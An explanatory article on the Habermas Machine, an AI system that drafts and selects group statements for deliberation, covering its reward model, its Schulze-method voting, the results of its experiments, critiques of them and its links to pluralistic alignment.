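# The Habermas Machine: AI mediation for finding common ground in groups

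## What the Habermas Machine is and how it writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that writes statements for small groups of people who disagree about a social or political question. Each member types a private opinion. From these opinions, the system drafts several short statements meant to win as much endorsement as possible from the whole group, and it chooses among them by predicting how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the machine and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024). They tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, who on the whole preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

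### Deliberation, mediation and common ground

The system is part of the work on deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions get their legitimacy from citizens exchanging reasons as well as from voting. The best-known practical form is the citizens' assembly. Organisers select ordinary people by lot to form a group that resembles the population, then ask them to discuss a contested issue and make recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies on questions of national policy.

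Assemblies are slow and expensive, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, only a few dozen people can take part at once. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, connect this to the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that it is hard to combine an equal say for everyone, mass participation and serious deliberation. A national vote provides equality and participation without much deliberation. An assembly lets its members deliberate as equals but excludes almost everyone else. The hope behind the Habermas Machine is that software could take in everyone's views and put them into words, which is the work that keeps groups small.

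The name refers to Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist. *Reason and Communication* (Fuchs, 2026) explains that his theory centres on the distinction between strategic action, in which people deal with one another to succeed at something, and communicative action, in which they try to reach an understanding about something in the world. Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors took one idea from this theory, that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. This is a rather selective borrowing. As Fuchs notes, understanding in Habermas's sense can lead to agreement but need not, and some theorists of democracy dispute the name altogether.

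The procedure draws at least as much on professional mediation. In caucus mediation, each party talks privately and only to the mediator, who then puts forward a proposal that all of them might accept. The Habermas Machine takes the mediator's place, so the participants never communicate directly with each other. People who write in private have less reason to say what they expect the others to approve of, and their opinions can stay anonymous. But as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper, talking face to face can build trust and empathy between opponents, and a private exchange with a computer offers little opportunity for either.

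The mediator looks for common ground, meaning what a group accepts as a shared basis for proceeding, which need not be what each member believes. Someone who opposes a policy may still endorse a statement that describes the disagreement fairly and records the conditions under which opponents could tolerate the policy. Endorsing a group statement therefore doesn't require being persuaded by it, and the experiments measured endorsement and persuasion separately.

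### One round of deliberation

For the experiments, the researchers wrote 175 questions, had a language model generate 10,000 similar ones, and kept about 5,500 after vetting them for safety, clarity and the potential to divide opinion. One was whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each group, usually of five people, discussed three questions in about an hour. Before starting, each member rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a position statement for each question, which restated the question as a claim.

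A round on a single question takes about 15 minutes. Each member first spends five minutes writing a personal opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and most people gave both a position and a reason. In an invented example about the voting age, one member might argue that people who can work and pay tax at 16 should have a say in how the government spends the money, and another that most 16-year-olds have too little experience of life outside school. The system takes all the opinions as input and generates several initial group statements.

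The members now rate how strongly they endorse each statement and, regardless of their own view, how good its argument is. They also rank the statements. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick an initial winner, and each member again writes in private, this time to criticize it. A member might object that the text gives the case against votes at 16 only half a sentence, or that it commits the group to something nobody proposed.

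The system then produces a set of revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the initial winner. The members rate and rank these as before, and the same rule picks a revised winner. Finally, the members say whether they prefer the initial or the revised winner, so a group can reject the revision. The round ends with a short survey about whether anyone's view has changed, and after the third question the members rate the position statements once more. They know throughout that an algorithm writes the group statements.

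In principle, a group could repeat the cycle of critique and revision as many times as it wanted. In the published experiments, each group went through it once.

### Drafting the candidates

The Habermas Machine contains two large language models, programs trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. Both began as versions of Chinchilla, a model DeepMind introduced in 2022, and were then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples of one particular task.

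The first is the generative model, which writes the drafts. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on material from earlier sessions, in which 578 groups with 2,473 members had discussed 1,630 questions. Each example paired a group's opinions, and any critiques, with a group statement that participants had rated as high in quality. The model learned to imitate these statements rather than follow written rules for a good compromise.

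The Habermas Machine drafts 16 candidate statements for each group. This number is adjustable, and the 2026 paper uses 32 as its example. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the same five opinions lead to different drafts, which may stress different points or strike a different balance. But no mechanism ensured this variety. According to Tessler and colleagues in 2026, the system only prevented the model from submitting exactly the same text twice. Several drafts may therefore differ by only a few words, and a compromise that appears in none of the 16 cannot win, however popular it would have been. The choice of voting rule, discussed below, deals with near-duplicate drafts but cannot supply a missing compromise.

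### Predicting how each member would vote

Reading and ranking 16 paragraphs on the voting age would be tedious for participants, so a second, much smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts their rankings. It is a personalized reward model. A reward model outputs a number for how much people would like a given text. This one takes one member's opinion, that member's critique if there is one, and one candidate statement, and returns a score for how much that member would agree with the statement. The system uses the same model for every member, and only the input text makes the prediction personal. For a group of five and 16 candidates, the model produces 80 scores.

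The training data came from the rankings that real participants had made. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so that someone who ranked four statements supplied six comparisons of the form "this person preferred *a* to *b*". They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two statements for a given person, the probability that this person prefers *a* is

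P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))]

When the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the parameters of the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices that people really made. (A second, auxiliary part of the training used the participants' ratings of quality, reduced to high or low.)

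The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score for one person would change none of that person's predicted choices. Each comparison in the training data also lies within a single person's ranking, so the comparisons give no direct reason to think that a score of 3 means the same strength of agreement for one member as for another. Adding such scores up across a group would therefore be risky. The Habermas Machine avoids this by converting each member's scores into a ranking and discarding the numbers, whereas a predecessor from 2022 combined the scores themselves. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give another reason to use rankings: a system that weighs strength of feeling invites people to exaggerate. The drawback is that a member who slightly prefers one draft counts for as much as a member who finds the alternative intolerable.

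The researchers compared their fine-tuned system with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, at the time a much larger and more modern model, and found some evidence that their system did better. They attributed their reward model's advantage to its training on human preferences for this task. The comparison is from 2024, though, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would do. The questions and human feedback data are public on GitHub and the research archive Zenodo, so others can train their own reward model.

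### Two elections, one of them simulated

The system then uses each member's predicted ranking as a ballot in a simulated election. All ballots have equal weight, and a ranked-voting rule called the Schulze method selects the winning draft. The system repeats this procedure several times to obtain the handful of statements that the participants see. The participants then rank those statements themselves in a real election, which the Schulze method also decides.

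Both elections use the same rule. The first uses predicted votes to choose which drafts the group sees, and the second uses participants' real votes to choose the winner from those drafts. A prediction cannot overrule a participant's actual ranking, but if the reward model wrongly predicts several members' preferences, the draft they would have liked best may never be shown to them, so they cannot vote for it.

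How often this happens depends on how accurately the model predicts people's preferences from a paragraph or two of their writing. Tessler and colleagues (2026) worry that the errors might fall unevenly, since language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the predictions made on their behalf and let them correct them, which the 2024 procedure did not do.

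### How the Schulze method finds a winner

Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), he counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the software project Debian, and lists the Habermas Machine among the computer systems that do so.

The method starts by comparing the options two at a time. For every pair it asks how many voters rank the first above the second. If one option beats each of the others in these head-to-head contests, it wins and there is nothing more to do. The difficulty is that there may be no such option. Suppose that seven people rank three statements, A, B and C, as follows:

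- three people rank A first, B second and C third;
- two people rank B first, C second and A third;
- two people rank C first, A second and B third.

A beats B and B beats C, each by 5 to 2, but C beats A by 4 to 3. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each of the seven people has a consistent ranking.

Schulze's solution uses chains of victories as well as direct ones. B loses to A head to head, but B beats C and C beats A, so a chain leads from B to A. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, measured here by the number of voters on the winning side. The chain from B through C to A has links of 5 and 4, so its strength is 4. For each pair of statements, the method finds the strongest chain in each direction and compares the two.

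| Pair | Head-to-head result | Strongest chains | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 5–2 | A to B: 5; B to C to A: 4 | A |
| A and C | C wins 4–3 | A to B to C: 5; C to A: 4 | A |
| B and C | B wins 5–2 | B to C: 5; C to A to B: 4 | B |

A comes out ahead of both B and C, so A wins. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest majority in the circle, the 4 to 3 preference for C over A, and keeps the two larger ones.

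In very small groups, the basic method may return several potential winners, and a further tie-breaking rule then has to choose between them. When five people submit rankings without ties, for example, a majority can only be 3, 4 or 5 votes strong, so two opposing chains will sometimes be equally strong.

### Why near-copies do not split the vote

Many voting rules can resolve a circle. Tessler and colleagues also wanted a rule with independence of clones, because a language model that drafts 16 statements from the same opinions is likely to write some that are nearly the same.

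*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and ran anyway as an independent. Together they took about 60% of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923.

The same can happen with statements. Suppose four of seven people prefer statement A to statement B, and then A\*, a copy of A with a few words changed, is added. Two of A's four supporters prefer the new wording and rank A\* first, so the first choices are 2 for A, 2 for A\* and 3 for B. If only first choices count, B wins because the more popular view appeared on the ballot twice. Head to head, however, B still loses to both A and A\* by 4 to 3. If B's three supporters all rank A above A\*, then A beats A\* by 5 to 2.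 Since A also beats B, it wins under the Schulze method, as it would have without the copy.

Other rules fail in the opposite direction. With three options, the Borda count gives two points to a voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. This time, suppose four people prefer B to A, three prefer A to B, and everyone ranks the copy, A\*, directly below A. B receives 8 points from its four supporters. A receives 6 points from its three supporters and 4 from B's supporters, who rank it second, for a total of 10. Adding the copy makes A win, even though more people prefer B. In a system that used the Borda count, the generative model could tilt the outcome by repeating a statement.

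The formal definition of clones, which Berker and colleagues take from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, depends on rankings rather than wording. A set of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with one of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from that set or which option wins from outside it. The Schulze method meets this condition, but two drafts with almost identical wording may not be clones. If two drafts differ only in using "should" or "could" in a sentence about the voting age, one member's predicted ranking may still put three other drafts between them. The guarantee then no longer strictly applies, although the method still uses pairwise majorities rather than first choices alone.

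Berker and colleagues also prove that an observer with very limited powers of calculation cannot follow a Schulze count and see that a clone makes no difference, although this is possible under some other rules with the same property. That could matter a good deal in a public election, where a candidate who does not trust the guarantee may withdraw for fear of splitting the vote. Drafts cannot withdraw, so the simulated election does not have this problem, but the result does matter for transparency. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues value the explicit voting rule as a transparent part of an otherwise opaque system. Anyone prepared to work through the chains can follow the rule, but most members of a group would probably have to take it on trust.

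## What the experiments with participants found

Tessler and colleagues evaluated the Habermas Machine in seven experiments, with data they collected between January and August 2023. They registered the sample sizes, data exclusion rules and main analyses in advance, which left them less room to select favorable results afterwards. The often-quoted total of 5,734 participants includes the people whose sessions supplied the training data, so each finding is based on far fewer people.

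### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred what they wrote. In each round, the other members compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

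This is a modest margin over amateurs, and we can infer little from it about professional mediators. The experiment also left out the critique phase, so it compared only first attempts. A good mediator might have gained a lot from hearing the group's objections. The machine could choose among 16 drafts, while a mediator spent several minutes on a single text.

Length also complicates the result. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, although the researchers had tried in several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected all of the participants' judgments. When the researchers controlled for it, the machine's statements still received higher endorsement, but they don't report the same for the rankings, which produced the 56% figure. The researchers consider beating humans less important than speed, since the machine needs only seconds.

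Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. There was no statistically detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, how well they included the minority's view or how polarising they were.

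The summary printed with the article nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. In the abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that participants rated its statements as more "unbiased". The closest support for either claim is the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a text can be free of its writer's opinion and still give one side of the group too little space. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, also lists fairness among the machine's advantages.

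### What the critiques added

The three main cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, went through the full procedure of opinions, critiques and revision. When participants chose between the initial winning statement and the revised one at the end of a round, they preferred the revision in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases.

People may like the revised text simply because they have worked on it, an effect psychologists call effort justification. To rule this out, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then ranked new statements, some from a machine that had received the critiques and some from one that had not. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, and this held after the researchers controlled for length.

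This is probably the best controlled of the seven experiments, because the same people put in the same effort and only the machine's input differed. It gives good reason to think that the content of the critiques improved the statements. It is unknown whether a second or third round would improve them further.

### Changes of opinion within groups

The researchers compared participants' ratings of each position statement before and after deliberation to see whether they changed their minds about the issues themselves. They measured group agreement, the percentage-point gap between the shares of members on the two sides. It rose by 8.6 points in the first main cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third.

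If a group of five splits three to two over lowering the voting age to 16, its group agreement is 20. If one member of the smaller side switches, the split becomes four to one and group agreement rises by 40 points to 60. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. Even so, it was enough to raise the share of unanimous groups in the first cohort from 22.8% to 38.6%. A group counted as unanimous if everyone was on the same side of neutral, even if one member agreed strongly and another barely.

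Participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Many people seem to have found that the group statement expressed their position better than they had, without feeling that the position had changed.

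To test whether reading others' opinions would have been enough to bring people together without mediation, the researchers recruited a further 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement did not change in these groups (an estimated fall of half a point was well within chance), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

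The article's summary describes this condition as a direct exchange of views, which could easily mislead. These participants never talked to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would. They also had no critique phase, so the mediated groups wrote and thought more about each question. Because the researchers recruited them as a separate cohort, differences between the samples may explain part of the contrast.

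An exploratory analysis of the human-mediator experiment found that opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the mediator's statement beat the machine's. The researchers suggest that caucus mediation itself, rather than anything distinctive about AI, may have produced the convergence. This doesn't establish that a person could do the job equally well, because the analysis covered only rounds in which the mediator had done unusually well, and the participants had also read the machine's statement.

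A critique in Communications of the ACM points out that the researchers did not measure how participants' attitudes towards one another changed. A group's opinions could become less divided without its members respecting or understanding their opponents any better.

### Minority views in the text and in the group

A mediator can make a group agree by writing whatever the majority wants. To check for this, the researchers measured where each text stood between the two sides of a question. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

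For each question, they embedded a sentence that agrees with the position, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagrees. The line between these two points serves as a scale. If *y* is the embedding of the agreeing sentence and *n* that of the disagreeing one, then the position of any text *t* along the line is

position(*t*) = (*t* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The formula gives 0 for the disagreeing sentence and 1 for the agreeing one, and features of the text unrelated to this direction don't affect the result. As a check, the researchers compared the positions of participants' written opinions with those people's own ratings. The correlation was 0.64, so the measure reflects a good deal about a person's stance but leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

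The researchers then treated the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions and estimated how much weight the minority received. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques shifted the text slightly towards the minority. If the majority's opinions lie at 0.2 on the scale and the minority's at 0.8, this change in weight moves the statement from about 0.37 to about 0.42.

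Participants' opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. A majority has more members to lose, so equal rates of switching would have favoured the minority. The tendency to switch to the majority was therefore stronger than it appears from these figures.

The two findings are compatible because one is about the text of the statements and the other is about the views of the people who read them. In a hypothetical group, four members support votes at 16 and one opposes them. The opponent complains that the first statement ignores how little 16-year-olds learn about politics at school. The revised statement supports the lower voting age on condition that schools teach the subject properly. It gives the opponent's view more than a fifth of the weight, and the opponent, now fairly satisfied, moves to "somewhat agree", which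 leaves no minority in the group. The published analyses do not test whether this happened often, but a text with a minority weight of 0.36 is still closer to the majority's view, so members of the minority usually have to change their views more to agree with it.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that people moved towards the majority position because most of the statements they read favoured that position. They found no relationship between the share of majority-leaning statements a group saw and its movement towards the majority.

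These results don't show whether a statement reported the minority's reasons accurately, because a sentence can shift a text along the scale while misrepresenting the minority. The outside raters could have noticed such errors, but they judged statements written without critiques, and they rated the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

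Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform and were not a cross-section of the country. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* wrongly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.)

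The assembly met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Each small group discussed the same nine questions, three per session. Real assemblies usually begin with fact-finding and expert testimony, but this one had neither. The members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and group agreement rose again. This makes it less likely that the main results are specific to people who use crowdsourcing platforms.

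All the groups discussed the same questions, so the researchers could also check whether opinions shifted in the same direction across the whole assembly. They found such a shift on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
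| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Tessler called the shifts small but significant at a public talk in February 2025 and said that opinions on deeply entrenched issues had largely stayed the same, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

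These analyses were exploratory, so their results call for some caution. If no opinion had shifted, nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. The results on prisons and asylum remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the other three may not. Every group also used the machine, so there is no comparison with people who thought about the same questions for an hour without it. Participants gave their final ratings at the end of each session, so it is unclear whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

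The shift towards easier asylum entry and fewer prisoners could mean that the language model was steering the groups. To test this, the researchers calculated the share of group statements in each discussion that fell on the "agree" side of the members' median opinion. If the machine's slant had moved people, groups that saw a larger share of these statements should have shifted more towards agreement. The estimated effect was not significantly different from zero (0.11, standard error 0.07).

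This makes it unlikely that lopsided statements were the main cause of the shifts. But the estimate is imprecise, and an effect twice as large would also fit the data. A more basic weakness is that the test relies on differences between groups, so it could not have detected a slant on asylum that was the same in every group. The scale also would not register a bias in which arguments the machine chose, or in how sympathetically it phrased them, if the overall stance stayed the same. The claim in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI" is therefore too strong.

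People might also have changed their positions because they trusted the source. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have seen the system as objective because they misunderstood its design, which depends on choices such as the ranking method and how to tune the models. An experiment that gave some groups the same statements under a human mediator's name would help show how much trust in the source affected the results.

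### Which component mattered most

The three main cohorts also took part in ablations, experiments that remove a component of a system to see how much worse it performs. The researchers compared the full machine with versions that lacked the fine-tuned writer, the simulated election or both. The simulated election predicts how each member would vote and chooses a statement accordingly. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that it did more to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed than training the model to write in the right style did. The researchers also kept 12 topics out of the training data to test whether the system could handle unfamiliar subjects.

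The fine-tuned system also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, which supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave Gemini a participant's opinion and had it rank the candidate statements on that person's behalf, either by asking for a ranking directly or by comparing the probabilities it assigned to each text. Both methods did better than chance but worse than the far smaller reward model, so in 2024 training on a few thousand people's rankings helped more with this task than Gemini's much greater general ability.

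### Replications and related trials

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of these experiments, and there appears to have been no field trial of the Habermas Machine itself. Several studies of other AI tools in groups address parts of the question.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member had information that the others lacked, and a group could identify the right candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, a language model that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without help. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025)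 reports that, in a similar setting, groups with an AI facilitator shared about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human one.

These results support the general idea that software can improve how a group works together. But the members talked to each other directly, and their task had a correct answer. That answer let Córdova and colleagues check whether the groups were agreeing on the right thing, which isn't possible when a group agrees on a question like the voting age.

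The trials outside the laboratory are smaller, and the systems they test are less like the Habermas Machine. In *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026) gave one group of residents in Kirklees, in northern England, an AI assistant that answered questions about local climate policy, while another group worked without it. Assessors who did not know which group had written which proposals scored the assisted group's about 37% higher. But the trial had only 29 people and one session per condition, so the difference could easily be due to who happened to attend. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the assistant supplied facts and left the mediating to human facilitators.

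The think tank Demos ran a larger trial in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents discussed adult social care over three online sessions. For part of the time they had no human facilitator, and software nudged people who had not spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that between 83% and 93% of participants felt able to share their ideas in these discussions, but some quieter members hardly spoke. The organisers consider it an open question whether groups can do without a facilitator.

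A public body that wanted to use the Habermas Machine would also have to persuade people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Those respondents judged the idea without seeing any AI output, whereas the UK participants had already signed up for a paid study and could read the statements themselves.

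## Using the system to combine people's differing values

The Habermas Machine grew out of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. The usual approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns which answers they tend to prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues objected in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) that RLHF treats people's preferences as those of one "generic" user. This does little harm when the model is summarising an article, because the article largely determines what a good summary contains. But there is no such standard for whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, and an average of everyone's ratings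 may match nobody's view.

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reflect many people's differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. Asked whether the voting age should be lowered, it would set out the main positions. A steerable model faithfully adopts whichever perspective the user specifies, so it would argue as a supporter or an opponent on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would, so it would answer "yes" about 40% of the time if 40% of the population agreed.

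A single endorsed statement fits none of these definitions well. It comes closest to the Overton form when it describes both sides of a dispute, since Sorensen and colleagues count a response as pluralistic in this sense if it brings together all the reasonable answers. But the Habermas Machine selects drafts for endorsement, not coverage, so it may leave out a reasonable view that most members dislike. Developers who want the full range of views can train a model to give it, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a small model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalized reward models under steerable pluralism, but the Habermas Machine uses its predictions of each member's preferences only to help choose one statement for the whole group.

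The machine is more useful where people with different values need a shared text, such as a rule that will apply to all of them. Rules for AI systems are one example. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the project as an early experiment in democratic AI. Anthropic later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model that it released.

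### The predecessor of 2022

Bakker and colleagues built the first version of the system at DeepMind. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, to write opinions on political questions. As in the later system, a fine-tuned Chinchilla model drafted 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with them. In this version, the drafts were based on three to five opinions. The system then selected the best candidate using a social welfare function, a formula that combines several people's agreement scores into one score for the group. Participants rated the results for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. They did not write critiques, and the system did not use an election.

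Groups preferred these statements to those of a prompted Chinchilla model more than 70% of the time. Part of the gain came from using the welfare function to choose among multiple drafts. On questions that had divided the group, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% when the same fine-tuned model drafted only one statement.

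The researchers also compared the statements with the other members' own opinions. Participants rated their favourite statement higher than their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics absent from the training data. This is an easier test than the later comparison with human mediators, because the people who wrote the opinions weren't trying to find a compromise. The researchers had discarded the ratings of about 31% of participants because they rated the same statements inconsistently when they saw them twice.

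The system's statements depended on what the group's members had written. To test whether it was just writing sensible paragraphs that almost anyone would like, Bakker and colleagues left one or two members' opinions out of the input without telling the group, then asked everyone to rate the result. The people left out agreed less with the statement, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about as highly as the others did. The effect is modest, though, and much of the statements' appeal may still have been general.

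### Choosing a welfare function

A welfare function contains a judgment about fairness. Bakker and colleagues used a family of functions from welfare economics, in which a single number, *α*, sets how much inequality between people matters. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the agreement scores of *n* people, the group's score is

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−*α*) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−*α*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*))

With *α* = 0 this is the ordinary average, which gives the utilitarian rule. As *α* grows, low scores pull the result down more, until only the lowest score counts. That extreme is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that society should be arranged to benefit its worst-off members the most. At *α* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores) replaces it.

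Suppose four members of a group would rate one statement 7 and the fifth would rate it 2, but all five would rate a blander alternative 5.

| *α* | Rule | Scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian (mean) | 6.00 | 5.00 | First |
| 1 | Bernoulli–Nash (geometric mean) | 5.45 | 5.00 | First |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 4.67 | 5.00 | Second |
| ∞ | Rawlsian (minimum) | 2.00 | 5.00 | Second |

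The choice changes at an *α* of about 1.6. The mathematics gives a designer no basis for setting *α* above or below that point, and the setting determines whether four enthusiastic people may outvote one who strongly objects.

The choice of rule made no reliable difference in practice. Bakker and colleagues ran an experiment in which the system selected statements by the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules, then scored the selections by all three rules using the participants' real ratings. No rule's selections did best by its own standard. Only one difference was clearly larger than chance. The utilitarian selections pleased the least satisfied member more than the Rawlsian ones did, even though the Rawlsian rule is meant to favour that member.

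The researchers suggest that the utilitarian selections already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, so the other rules could add little. The candidates may also have been too similar, since one model wrote all 16 from the same opinions, and they may seldom have differed as starkly as those in the table. About half the questions did not divide the group.

Another possible reason is that the reward model, like its successor, learned only the differences between one person's scores and not their overall level. If the model scored the dissenter in the example four points too high on both statements, the utilitarian rule would still choose the first, because both totals would rise equally. But the Rawlsian rule would switch to the first statement, because its lowest score would now be 6, compared with 5 for the second. A rule that depends on the lowest score is thus more sensitive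 to this kind of error. The choice of welfare function may therefore still matter, even though it had no visible effect with these candidates and predictions.

### From scores to rankings

The 2024 system keeps only each member's ranking, which avoids comparing scores between people but is also a choice about fairness. In the example, four members rank the first statement higher and one ranks the second higher, so the first wins 4 to 1. The ballots don't show that the dissenter would rate the winner at 2, and the result would be the same if that person rated the first statement 6 and the second 7. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could adjust the voting rule to amplify minority voices. They kept the rule unchanged in the 2024 experiments, where minorities gained weight in the revised statements after the critiques.

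### What a fair vote cannot repair

The simulated election can only be as fair as the generative model's drafts and the reward model's predicted rankings allow. If all 16 drafts support lowering the voting age to 16, opponents have an equal say but can choose only among statements they reject. Tessler and colleagues propose that individual drafts should lean in different directions, so that together they reflect the spread of opinion in the group. They suggest checking this with embeddings, the numerical measure of a text's stance used in the 2024 analysis. They concede that this test is imperfect, because a good compromise may frame the issue in a way that does not fall between the original opinions.

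Prediction raises a different problem, because an equal vote helps people less if the model predicts their vote wrongly. In a group that splits three to two between two drafts, one wrong prediction can reverse the result. These errors may affect some people more often than others, which would put them at a disadvantage, whereas random errors would only make the system less accurate. The way people write could be one cause, and another could be gaps in the training data, in which over-65s, for example, were underrepresented. The virtual citizens' assembly produced similar results, which is somewhat reassuring about the average participant but can't rule out poor predictions for a small subgroup. Tessler and colleagues call for tests aimed at particular subgroups.

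They also describe some technical remedies. The system could keep a range of possible rankings for each person instead of a single best guess, use a voting rule that a few wrong ballots cannot easily sway, or ask a clarifying question when its prediction of someone's preferences is uncertain. Asking seems the most promising, because even a voting rule that allows for uncertainty cannot recover a preference that the model has predicted wrongly with high confidence.

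### Insincere opinions

The procedure also relies on people saying what they really think. In the seven-voter example used to explain the Schulze method, statement A wins. Two of the voters rank B first, C second and A last. If both pretend to prefer C to B, C beats each of the other statements by 4 to 3 and wins, so they get their second choice instead of their last. Either of them acting alone could force a tie between A and C.

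Replacing the Schulze method would not remove this possibility. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. Under any such rule, if at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how easily voters can recognise the opportunity.

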